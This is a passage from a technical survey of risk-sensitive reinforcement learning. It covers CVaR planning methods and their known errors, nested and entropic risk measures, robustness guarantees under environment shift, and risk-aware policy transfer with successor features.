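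In the coin example, suppose the gap after heads is x, between 0 and 20. The certain 0 leaves a shortfall of x, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of (x + 8)/2, so the agent gambles if x is above 8. This rule is the same at both risk levels, and the planner chooses the best starting threshold for each. At α = 0.5, the best threshold is 20, which gives 20 − 2 × 0.25 × 28 = 6. After heads the agent still aims for 20, so it gambles as planned. At α = 0.2, the best threshold is 0, so the agent takes the certain 0.

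The method is correct but awkward to learn with, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain. The learner receives no signal until the end of the episode, when it learns its shortfall, even if the original task gives useful rewards at every step. In a discounted task without an end, that signal never comes. The update for the value v of a state and gap is then

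v(s, x) = maxₐ γE[v(s′, (x − r)/γ)]

which contains no reward of its own. Setting v to zero everywhere satisfies this equation in every task, so an algorithm can settle on zero and learn nothing. The correct solution also satisfies it, but its values grow without limit as the gap grows. Updates reliably lead there only from a restricted family of starting functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that family.

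Muni and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step for narrowing the gap:

r̃ = x⁺ − (x − r)⁺

Here x⁺ is the gap if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the gap is 10 and the undiscounted rewards are 4, 3 and 1. Bäuerle and Ott's version gives the agent nothing for three steps and then −2, while the new version gives 4, 3 and 1. The totals are −2 and 8, which differ by the starting gap of 10. No policy can change the starting gap, so both versions rank policies in the same order. If the last reward were 5, the new version would give the agent only 3 for it, because only 3 of the gap would remain.

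With these rewards, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Gaps larger than the largest possible discounted return need no separate entries, so the table covers a limited range of gaps. Muni and colleagues round the gap to a grid and bound the resulting error, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. They also derive a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience without a model of the environment. One run covers every α because only the starting gap differs between levels.

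### Tracking the risk level

Many researchers preferred to track the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, because the total reward can range much more widely. Their approach starts from an imaginary opponent who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The lowest average return that the opponent can cause is the CVaR. Pflug and Pichler showed how to divide the opponent's interference into steps. If C(s, α) is the CVaR from state s under a fixed policy, then

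C(s, α) = min over ξ of Σₛ′ P(s′) ξ(s′) [r + γC(s′, αξ(s′))]

The opponent multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ(s′), and the risk level from there is αξ(s′). In the coin example, the opponent doubles the probability of heads and rules out tails. The risk level after heads is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, at which CVaR is the plain average. This higher level makes the agent less cautious after bad luck, so it compares 6 with 0 and gambles, as planned.

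In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended the formula from evaluating a policy to choosing one. At each state and risk level, their formula picks the action with the best result after the opponent's response. They stored values at a limited number of risk levels, interpolated between them and bounded the error. They also claimed to prove that the formula gives the optimal policy for every starting risk level at once. Many later methods relied on this claim, including Rigter and colleagues' method for agents that are unsure of their environment.

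The claim is false. Hau, Delage and colleagues give a counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). It uses α = 0.5 and involves a single decision. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In one state, it receives a reward of 10. In the other, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

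If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of episodes return 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, 20% of all episodes return −50 and the rest of the worst half return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but Chow and colleagues' equation gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. Let ζ be the probability that the opponent gives to the state with the decision.

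| Action | Score for a given ζ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 10 − 10ζ | 0, at ζ = 1 |
| Gamble | the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50 | −14, at ζ = 0.4 |
| Whichever is better for that ζ | the larger of the two scores above | 4, at ζ = 0.6 |

A real agent commits to an action before the opponent picks the worst ζ for it. In the equation, the agent chooses its action after seeing the risk level that ζ determines. It takes the certain 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and the gamble when ζ is above 0.6, so the opponent cannot push the score below 4. No actual policy can switch in this way. A finer grid of levels doesn't remove the error, because rounding doesn't cause it. The two actions tie at the risk level that produces the score of 4, so an agent that happens to choose the gamble has a CVaR of −14 while its designer sees a score of 4.

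The equation still gives the correct 6 in the coin example, and Pflug and Pichler's formula is valid for evaluating a fixed policy, which Hau and colleagues suspect is why the mistake went unnoticed. Value-at-risk is unaffected because its formula takes a maximum over the levels instead of a minimum, and two maximisations give the same result in either order. Tracking the reward so far is also unaffected. For entropic value-at-risk, Hau and colleagues show that an earlier formula of this kind fails even when the policy is fixed.

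Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the tracked level. They prove that the equation never underestimates such a policy's true CVaR, so any error makes it look safer than it is. The two values agree only if the planner can assign risk levels to all histories under three conditions:

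1. The levels start at α and end at α times the opponent's total multiplier for each history in the true CVaR.
2. At every step, the average of the next levels equals the current level.
3. The policy, given the assigned level, takes the action that the history records.

In a worked example that adds a third action to the counterexample, the algorithm assigns a level of 0.5 to the decision state and chooses a safe action there. The true CVaR of that policy requires a level of 1 at the same state, but at level 1 the policy would have chosen a different action, and no assignment of levels meets all the conditions.

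The same example shows that no single policy that tracks the risk level is best for every starting level. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the level at the decision state is always 0.5, but the best action is different each time. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. An agent that tracks the gap can distinguish these cases because each starting level gives it a different starting gap, so one table can cover them all.

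### Measuring risk again at every step

Another option is to change the objective so that it fits the Bellman equation. The measures discussed so far are static, which means that they apply once to the whole return. In 2010, Ruszczyński proposed nested measures for MDPs, which apply again at every step. For CVaR, the equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ CVaR_α[r + γV(s′)]

where the risk is over the next state. The agent needs no memory, and it never wants to depart from its plan. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives conditions under which backward planning finds the best policy for such measures when rewards are discounted.

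*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency as a rule for comparing two streams of costs. If both have the same cost now and the first is no riskier than the second from the next stage on, the first must also be no riskier now. Under a few basic conditions, every measure that obeys this rule has the nested form, so a designer who insists on time consistency is limited to nested measures.

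In the coin example, the nested agent takes the certain 0 after heads, and its score at the start is also 0. If it had to gamble, its score would be −8, although the worst half of whole episodes would average 6. The score is lower because the nested measure takes the worst half of the worst half, which here is the worst quarter.

This compounding can become extreme. Suppose an agent gains or loses 1 on each of ten fair coin flips. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR of its total is about −2.5. The nested CVaR is −10 because it treats every flip as a loss, although the agent loses all ten in only one episode out of 1,024. Chow and colleagues explain that static CVaR gives the imaginary opponent one budget of 1/α for the whole episode, while nested CVaR renews that budget at every step. Nested coherent measures are equivalent to robust planning with a rectangular set, which can be too cautious for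 the same reason.

Nested risk can also be less cautious than static risk. Suppose an even coin flip leads either to a certain −5 or to a lottery that pays −100 with probability 0.1 and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is −14.5, because the worst half of outcomes includes the rare −100. The nested CVaR is only −5. The lottery's own CVaR is 60, so the worst half at the first step is the certain −5, and the possible −100 doesn't affect the result.

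Nested CVaR also depends on when chance events occur, even if the distribution of returns stays the same. On Route A, one draw with a 5% probability of a fall gives a nested CVaR of −10 at α = 0.1, the same as the static CVaR. If the same total risk is spread evenly over the two steps on the ledge, with at most one fall, the nested CVaR is about −7.7. A designer therefore cannot translate a nested score into a statement about the worst tenth of episodes, which is why Muni and colleagues consider nested policies harder to interpret. They also report that these policies are often overly conservative. Nested risk is most suitable when someone actually judges the agent afresh at each step, or when a consistent plan matters more than a clear description of the tail.

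### The entropic exception

The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], is static but still has a Bellman equation when returns are undiscounted. The exponential turns the sum of rewards into a product, exp(−βr) exp(−βG′), so the planner can average over the future first and account for the next reward afterwards:

V(s) = maxₐ { −(1/β) log E[exp(−β(r + V(s′)))] }

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives a recursion of this kind for evaluating a policy and credits the underlying theory to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that some policy is then optimal from every state and time onwards, which does not hold for risk measures in general. In the coin example, the agent gambles if β is below about 0.07. It makes the same choice before and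 after the flip, because the prize for tails adds the same amount to the exponential average of both plans.

Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, proves that this family, which includes the plain average, is the only one among continuous measures that standard dynamic programming can optimise exactly. A suitable measure must meet two conditions:

- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. CVaR fails because an even chance of 100 makes the gamble better than the certain 0, although the gamble is worse on its own.
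- **Translation:** adding the same amount to two options never reverses their order. The probability of earning at least 10 fails because the better option depends on how much the agent has already earned.

The result also applies to distributional methods. An agent that has the whole distribution of returns and picks the action with the best CVaR at every step may still not optimise the CVaR of the whole episode. Adding the reward so far to the state solves this, but Marthe warns that planning can then take exponential time, since the number of possible totals may double at every step.

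Marthe suggests using entropic policies to approximate the policy with the best CVaR. A planner computes the best policy for each of a range of β values, then picks the one with the best CVaR. On the three routes, the candidates are A, B and C in order of increasing β, and the planner correctly picks C at α = 0.1. The result can be inexact because the policy with the best CVaR overall may not be optimal for any β.

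Discounting complicates the entropic measure. If ρ_β is the entropic measure with caution β, then

ρ_β(r + γG′) = r + γρ_βγ(G′)

Each step multiplies the agent's risk aversion by γ, so the agent approaches risk neutrality over time. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, it refuses the gamble on 20 or −8 if the choice comes six or fewer steps later, but accepts it if the choice comes seven or more steps later. The best action depends on the time, so a planner has to include the step number in the state. CVaR avoids this because multiplying all returns by γ doesn't change their ranking under CVaR.

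Moghimi and colleagues extend planning with a reward record to time-dependent policies, which covers the entropic measure, mean-variance objectives and other forms of discounting. For tasks without an end, they follow the risk-sensitive policy for a fixed number of steps, then switch to a risk-neutral one, and they bound the resulting loss. A designer can also apply the entropic measure separately at each step with the same β. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this version always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. However, it no longer measures the entropic risk of the discounted return.

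Even fewer risk objectives can be optimised over many steps when the risk comes from not knowing which environment is the true one. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) apply a risk measure to a policy's average return across uncertain environments. Among measures that depend only on the distribution of these averages, and under mild further conditions, dynamic programming works for only three: the worst case, the best case and the plain average. Finding the best policy for the plain average is still NP-hard if one environment is drawn at the start and kept, but it is easy if a new environment is drawn at every step. Exact methods for other measures need extra memory or a nested form.

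| Objective | Memory beyond state and time | Exact method | Known hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | none | Bellman equation | efficient |
| Occupancy limits | none, but may need random actions | linear programme | efficient |
| Worst case over a rectangular set | none | robust Bellman equation | efficient; NP-hard for general sets |
| Average with a variance limit | reward so far, and random actions | planning over all possible totals | NP-hard; still NP-hard with small rewards if the agent cannot track them |
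| Average minus a variance penalty | reward so far | planning over all possible totals | EXPTIME-hard; PSPACE-hard without loops |
| Static value-at-risk | risk level or reward so far | Bellman equation on the larger state | continuous extra variable |
| Static CVaR | reward so far | Bellman equation for each threshold, then the best threshold | continuous extra variable; possible totals can grow exponentially |
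| Static entropic risk | none | exponential Bellman equation | efficient for a fixed number of steps; endless discounted tasks need a cut-off |
| Nested CVaR | none | Bellman equation with CVaR at each step | efficient |

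## Whether caution learned in training survives a change of environment

An agent that optimises a risk measure judges policies by their returns in training, but its owner cares about returns at deployment. A policy with a good CVaR in training provably also has a good average return in a range of other environments, including many that the designer never specified. This range excludes environments with outcomes that could not occur in training, such as the flooded corridor.

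### CVaR as a worst case

The theorem rests on the dual form of CVaR, which uses the same imaginary opponent as planning with a tracked risk level. With ξ as the opponent's multiplier for each possible outcome of an episode, it reads

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of E[ξG], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

The risk envelope is the set of all multipliers that meet both conditions. The opponent does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by the maximum, 1/α, until the new probabilities add up to 1, and setting the rest to zero. This leaves the worst α share of episodes, whose average is the CVaR.

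On Route A at α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the probability of a fall from 5% to 50%, which gives the CVaR of −10.

Suppose the policy stays fixed and the deployment environment makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was in training. The CVaR in training is the lowest average return possible in any such environment, so the average return at deployment cannot be lower. Maximising CVaR therefore selects the policy with the highest guaranteed average return across these environments.

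The crumbled ledge makes a fall six times as likely, which is within the limit of ten. Route A is guaranteed an average of at least −10, and its actual average is −2. At α = 1/6 the guarantee would be exactly −2. Designers can choose α by setting 1/α to the largest factor by which they think the simulator might understate the probability of a bad outcome. The axioms for risk measures don't provide a way to make this choice. Godbout and Durand call 1/α a perturbation budget.

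The guarantee covers the average return at deployment but not the worst episodes there. On the crumbled ledge, the worst tenth of episodes all return −30, below the guaranteed average of −10. To protect the worst tenth against a sixfold change, the designer has to train at α = 0.1/6, or about 0.017.

### One budget for the whole episode

Chow and colleagues restated the dual form in terms of errors in the transition probabilities. This result is separate from their planning algorithm, which later proved faulty. The opponent multiplies the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δₜ, and the product of these factors along any path may not exceed a budget η:

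δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

Their Proposition 1 states that the lowest average return the opponent can cause equals the CVaR at α = 1/η. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the opponent's factors is the multiplier ξ for the whole path. With a budget of 10, the opponent can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions each about 3.2 times as likely.

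Chow and colleagues let each factor depend only on the time and the latest transition, but Grand-Clément points out that the altered probabilities generally have to depend on the whole history. Suppose an agent gains 1 for heads and loses 1 for tails on each of three fair coin flips, and α = 0.5. The worst half of episodes are the four sequences with at least two tails. To produce only these, the opponent must force the third flip to be tails if the first two were one heads and one tails, but leave it fair if both were tails. When the second flip is tails, the third flip's probabilities therefore depend on the first. Real changes of environment seldom depend on history in this way, so although the guarantee still holds, CVaR can be more pessimistic than any realistic change would justify. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases a method for training robust policies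 on the dual form.

A shared budget suits rare, isolated failures better than small errors that recur at every step. Suppose a robot makes 200 moves per episode, and its chance of slipping on each move doubles from 5% to 10%. A typical episode now has 20 slips, and an episode with 20 slips is about 62 times as likely as it was in training. This exceeds a budget of 10, although no single transition became more than twice as likely.

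### Nested and entropic risk

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved the equivalence between nested risk and robust planning for certain coherent measures. For nested CVaR, the opponent may choose any next-state distribution p that satisfies

p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a) / α for every next state s′

At α = 0.5, the resulting rectangular set includes the environment where slips are twice as likely on all 200 moves.

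Osogami also proved that the exponential objective behind the entropic risk measure is equivalent to a robust problem with a KL penalty. In Grand-Clément's notes, the formula for returns is

ρ_β(G) = min over P′ of { E′[G] + (1/β) KL(P′ ‖ P) }

where E′ is the average under the changed probabilities P′. On Route A at β = 0.1, the opponent raises the probability of a fall to 74%. The average return drops to −19.7 and the opponent pays a penalty of 16.6, which gives the entropic value of about −3.0.

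The formula implies that the average return at deployment is at least ρ_β(G) − KL(P′ ‖ P)/β. This guarantee weakens gradually as the deployment environment differs more from the training environment. For the crumbled ledge, the divergence is 0.32, so the average return is guaranteed to be at least about −6.3.

KL divergence is also better suited to small, repeated errors. Each of the robot's 200 moves adds about 0.021 to the divergence, for a total of 4.1. Entropic value-at-risk allows a total divergence of up to log(1/α), so it covers the doubled slips at α = 0.016. The table shows the levels at which each measure includes the changed environment.

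| Risk measure | Limit on the opponent | Fall probability from 5% to 30%, once | Slip probability from 5% to 10%, on 200 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | each path at most 1/α times as likely | α up to 0.17 | no practical α |
| Nested CVaR | each transition at most 1/α times as likely | α up to 0.17 | α up to 0.5 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | total KL divergence at most log(1/α) | α up to 0.72 | α up to 0.016 |

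Static CVaR fails in the last column because it limits how much more likely any path can become, and the path on which the robot slips on all 200 moves becomes 2²⁰⁰ times as likely.

### Outcomes that were impossible in training

Like KL sets, all these guarantees cover only changes in the probabilities of outcomes that were possible in training. The entropic guarantee therefore gives no bound if a new outcome can occur at deployment.

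| Route | Harshest reweighting at α = 0.1 | Average under it | Average after the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ledge) | falls in 50% of episodes | −10 | −2 (crumbled) |
| B | bad outcome in every episode | 2 | 7 (unaffected) |
| C (corridor) | none possible | 6 | −14 (flooded) |

The CVaR agent takes Route C because that route has the highest guaranteed return. If the ledge crumbles, the CVaR agent gets 6, which is 8 more than the average of −2 for a risk-neutral agent on the ledge. If the corridor floods, the CVaR agent gets −14, which is 22 less than the risk-neutral agent's unchanged average of 8.

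Lowering α makes the agent more cautious about training returns, but this only strengthens its preference for the corridor. The corridor's CVaR is 6 at every α, while the scores of the other two routes fall or stay the same.

Floods in training would change the agent's choice only if they were common enough. If the corridor floods in a share q of training episodes, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6 − 200q for any q up to 0.1. At q = 1% the score is 4 and the agent still takes the corridor. It switches to Route B once q exceeds 2%. In noisy environments few outcomes have a probability of exactly zero, but an outcome that occurs once in a billion episodes has almost no effect on CVaR at any usable α.

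Designers can avoid the restriction by adding the hazard to the training environments, as in EPOpt, or by planning against an ambiguity set that allows new outcomes, such as the Wasserstein sets that Zhu and colleagues survey. Both approaches require information that training returns do not contain.

### Moved obstacles and moved lava

Chow and colleagues tested whether a cautious plan still works when the map contains errors. A vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move adds 1 to the total cost, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Hitting an obstacle adds 40 and ends the trip. Using the original map, they computed one policy to minimise the average total cost and another to minimise its CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring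 cell, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The cautious policy reduced failures from over 30% to about 1%, and its successful trips cost only 4% more. Both policies came from the same map and neither used a neural network, so differences in data or regularisation cannot explain the gap.

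The theorem does not predict this result, because a collision in a cell that was free on the original map had zero probability in planning. A better explanation is that the random moves made any route beside an obstacle risky during planning, so the cautious policy stayed farther from obstacles. This margin also helped when the obstacles moved by one cell, but it would not have helped with a new obstacle in the middle of the detour.

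The risk-neutral policy also had only a weak incentive to avoid obstacles, since a collision was penalized only about twice as heavily as a successful trip. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty moderate partly to limit computation. A larger penalty might have given the risk-neutral policy a similar margin, but they don't report testing this.

The lava world that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 poses a similar problem without random moves. They trained A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, for a million steps, then tested them with the bridge over the lava moved. The average returns in the test were −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Neither algorithm used a risk measure, and Leike and colleagues did not test the cautious route they suggested as a remedy.

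CVaR alone would probably not have produced that route. Moves in the lava world always succeed, so a fixed path along the edge of the lava has the same return in every episode, and its CVaR equals its average return at every α. If that path is shorter than one with a safety margin, the CVaR agent prefers it, just as an agent maximizing average return would. The agent's own exploratory moves make the edge dangerous early in training, but Rainbow's exploration rate falls to 1% by the end. Bumping into a wall suggests that the network had not learned how to respond to an unfamiliar map, and has little to do with recklessness.

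### Cautious robots under several kinds of shift

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compared a policy trained with PPO to five CVaR policies with α between 0.05 and 0.75, all for a four-legged robot. It tested all six in eight environments outside the training range, with changes in control, sensing, terrain and collisions.

| Test environments | Best policy |
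|---|---|
| Brownian (drifting noise in velocity readings), Delay, Rough, Push | smaller α gave higher average and tail performance |
| Friction, Jitter | CVaR at α = 0.25 |
| Gain, Incline | PPO |

In the Brownian and Delay environments, the policy with α = 0.05 had nearly twice the average and CVaR of PPO. PPO did best in the two environments closest to training. This pattern fits the dual form, in which training with a small α prepares the policy for large changes but somewhat lowers its performance when the change is small. The near-doubling is stronger evidence than the number of wins, because CVaR had five policies in the comparison and PPO had one.

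*DiffCVaR* (2026) tested a robot that had to reach its goal among more obstacles, or larger ones, than in training. One baseline controller used CVaR in a barrier function, a constraint meant to keep the robot away from unsafe states. It had no advantage, succeeding in 40.4% of runs with more obstacles and 47.2% with larger ones, compared with 42.4% and 49.6% for plain reinforcement learning.

A method that learns to adapt its risk level reached 88.2% and 95.2%, and its runs took two to three times as long. Both methods that use CVaR apply it to a safety constraint rather than to the return of a whole episode, so the results don't test the theorem directly. They do show that using CVaR somewhere in a controller does not make it robust.

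Han and colleagues also compared their Bayesian dynamic programming method with ordinary Q-learning and nested CVaR. They saved policies at 20 stages of training and tested them with altered transition probabilities. Their method had the lowest worst-case costs for most stages, which suggests that caution about the environment helped more than caution about chance alone.

### Caution, regularisation and training data

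An algorithm may do better after a shift for reasons other than its risk measure. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 robust learning algorithms, distinguishes methods that change the objective or algorithm from methods that change the training data. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) observe in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* that most studies compare a risk-sensitive algorithm only with its risk-neutral version. Many experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of changing the objective or algorithm from those of changing the training data.

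Enders and colleagues ran a broader comparison. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid, picks up items one at a time and carries them to a fixed target. The reward is −1 for each move and +15 for each delivery. Items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. They trained the agent on one spatial distribution of items and tested it on twelve, including the original. For the eleven new distributions, the table shows how much each method improved on a simple greedy rule, as a share of the improvement achieved by a risk-neutral agent trained on the new distribution.

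| Training method | Share of achievable improvement |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral soft actor-critic | 20% |
| Entropic risk measure | up to 53% |
| Lasting bonus for random actions | up to 60% |
| At least 40% of item locations replaced by uniformly random ones | about 60–80% |

The entropic agent did much better than the risk-neutral one. A bonus for randomness did slightly better than the entropic agent, and more varied data did best. Combining the risk measure with the randomness bonus gave no further improvement. Penalising large network weights, a common form of regularisation, did not help.

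The entropic agent did better on the original distribution, and it beats the agent with the randomness bonus overall if that distribution counts for at least 37% of the score. Varied data also require a simulator the designer can alter and some knowledge of how to alter it, while the risk measure requires neither.

However, aversion to chance in the environment is unlikely to have produced the gain from 20% to 53%. The entropic measure takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials over next states, but the recorded data contain only one next state for each action. Enders and colleagues use this single state in place of the average and acknowledge that this biases the estimate. The effect is larger than that suggests, because with only one next state the logarithm and the exponential cancel, except for the spread caused by the agent's own random choice of its next action. The network then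 averages over next states in the ordinary way when it fits these estimates.

The algorithm penalises states where the agent's own random actions could turn out badly, but not states where items might appear in unlucky places. So for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the update is identical to the risk-neutral one. This makes the algorithm closer to regularisation than to the entropic objective.

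Part of the gain may also come from better learning. Except at extreme settings, the risk-averse agent did better than the risk-neutral one on the original distribution as well. Enders and colleagues attribute this to lower variance, which helps training converge on a good policy. An agent that learned its original task better may also do better on related tasks, whether or not it is cautious.

A risk measure can also help by limiting the influence of misleadingly good outcomes in the training data. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) studies single treatment decisions. In one test, the training outcomes contained heavy-tailed noise with some extremely high values, while the test outcomes contained only ordinary noise. Rules based on the lower tail of outcomes did substantially better than a rule based on the average, because the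 extreme values distorted the average more than the lower tail. Since the noise was milder in testing than in training, the experiment provides no evidence that these rules protect against new dangers.

Training against an explicit set of changed environments, called an ambiguity set, can bring large gains when the later change is of the expected kind. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trained policies with ambiguity sets of different radii and then tested them without further learning. In the original environment, robust training lowered the average return from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35. Under a large shift in the transitions, it raised the average return from 0.037 to 0.214 with a radius of 0.1 and to 0.254 with a radius of 0.2. Larger radii brought little further benefit. The ambiguity set and the test both varied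 the transitions, however, and *RobustRLlib* warns that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to others.

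## Choosing the risk objective before training or at deployment

Designers must also decide when to specify the risk objective. Some train the policy to avoid risk, so that the agent acts cautiously from its first step without anyone having to specify the hazard. Others train a varied set of policies to maximise average return, then add a risk penalty once they know the hazard. Chehade and colleagues favour the second approach because safety requirements often change after training, such as when a site manager closes off an area. Retraining for every change is slow and expensive, and operators sometimes cannot retrain a model already in use.

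In the three-route example, either approach can fail. An agent trained for CVaR at α = 0.1 keeps taking Route C after the flood, even when everyone on the site knows about the water, because its policy cannot use the warning. An agent with a policy for each route can switch. But if it chooses by average return and nobody notices that the ledge has crumbled, it stays on the ledge, while the CVaR agent is safe in the corridor.

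### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

An agent that reuses a source policy, meaning one trained beforehand and left unchanged, first has to know how well it would do on the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a fast way to compute this for tasks that have the same dynamics but different rewards. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

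r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ lists facts about a step, such as how much food the agent picked up, and w gives the worth of each feature on the current task. The successor features of source policy i are the discounted totals of these facts that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The average return is then Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w. The agent learns ψᵢ once, and for a new task it only multiplies by the new weights. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. If every possible transition has its own feature, ψᵢ counts discounted visits, so it contains the same information as an unnormalised occupancy that starts from s and a.

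With several source policies, the agent can do better than pick one of them. Generalised policy improvement takes the action with the highest value under any source:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose an agent passes through two rooms. The first offers 3 units of food or 1 of water, and the second offers 1 of food or 3 of water. One source policy always takes food and the other always takes water. On a new task where every unit is worth 1, each policy collects 4. Taking food in the first room and then following the water policy gives 6, so the agent takes the food in the first room and the water in the second.

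Barreto and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best source policy from every state. If each value is off by at most ε, the combined policy falls short of the best source policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The method depends on the dynamics staying the same. Suppose the flood lowers the reward for each of the four corridor steps by 5. Updating w immediately lowers the value of Route C from 6 to −14. But if the ledge crumbles, the expected number of falls per crossing rises from 0.05 to 0.30. That number is part of ψ, so the agent's values for Route A stay wrong until it relearns ψ.

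### Carrying a variance penalty from task to task

*Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) adds risk to this scheme. It first shows that an agent can lose the caution it learned in training when it reuses its policies without a risk term. In the paper's example, an agent whose movements are partly random crosses a grid with two types of trap. It has one policy for a task where both types carry a penalty of 20 and another for a task where neither carries a penalty, and both policies are optimal for a risk-averse agent. On the new task, only the first type carries the penalty. The agent takes a hazardous route if it combines the two policies by average return, but if it evaluates them with a risk measure, it combines parts of both into the best cautious route.

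Their objective is the entropic risk measure, which they approximate by the mean and variance. With β as the degree of caution, the score of a source policy is

ψᵢ(s, a) · w − (β/2) wᵀ Σᵢ(s, a) w

where Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of the discounted or undiscounted feature totals. It shows how much each total varies between episodes and how the totals vary together. The agent can change both w and β after training without learning anything new. The designer thus chooses the strength of the caution at deployment, but has already settled on variance as the kind of risk.

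The improvement guarantee also holds for the entropic measure. The combined policy is at most 2nε worse than the best source, where n is the number of steps left and ε is the largest error in the scores. But ε includes the error of the mean-variance approximation, which is already above 7 on Route A at β = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare disasters, where caution matters most.

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method on a building with four rooms. The agent collects objects whose rewards change from task to task, and traps occasionally end the episode with a penalty. Over 128 tasks, the number of failures per task gradually fell for the risk-aware agent and rose slightly for the risk-neutral one. The risk-aware agent also collected less reward, because it stayed out of two rooms that contained both objects and traps.

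In a second test, a simulated robot arm called Reacher learned to reach four targets and then had to reach eight others. Most of the regions with random penalties lay around the new targets. The risk-aware agent failed much less often than the risk-neutral agent with successor features, and learned to hover near a target without entering the region around it. However, the ratio of its average return to the standard deviation of its return was not higher on every task. Gimelfarb and colleagues attribute some of the remaining variation to unstable policies and poor generalisation, which a variance penalty does not fix.

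A rival group found that the penalty also discourages the agent from pursuing unlikely rewards. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the four rooms with added objects that had a 5% chance of giving a positive reward. The risk-aware agent did not collect them.

Feng and colleagues instead use a second set of weights to describe safety. The agent has two values for each source policy, the average return and the expected safe time, and it maximises the first plus λ times the second. The best λ depends on the new task, so the agent estimates it at deployment from the values of the source policies, raising λ when the expected safe time falls short of the requirement. (The printed update compares the requirement with the return instead, which looks like a misprint.) In the four rooms, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing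 it at 0 or 1, and frequent estimates worked better than occasional ones. When the unsafe regions caused failures only 5% or 3.5% of the time, the method was about as safe as the variance penalty, but it did not penalise unusually high returns.

### Practising widely and planning pessimistically

Successor features assume that the agent's movements have the same effects as in training. The cautious adaptation method of Zhang, Cheung and colleagues is for cases where they don't. They compare it to an experienced driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds. The agent proceeds as follows:

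1. It practises in many source environments where accidents do no real harm. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and, in one version, whether that state is catastrophic. During practice it plans for the highest average reward.
2. In the target environment, it uses the networks to simulate many possible outcomes of each plan it considers.
3. It scores the plans pessimistically, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again.
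4. It retrains the networks on what it has observed. As their predictions become more certain, its caution fades.

The agent never sees which environment it is in, so the networks' predictions have to cover everything that happened during training. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues tried two pessimistic scores. The reward version averages the worst half of the predicted returns, which is CVaR at α = 0.5. The state version subtracts a penalty proportional to the predicted probability of a catastrophe.

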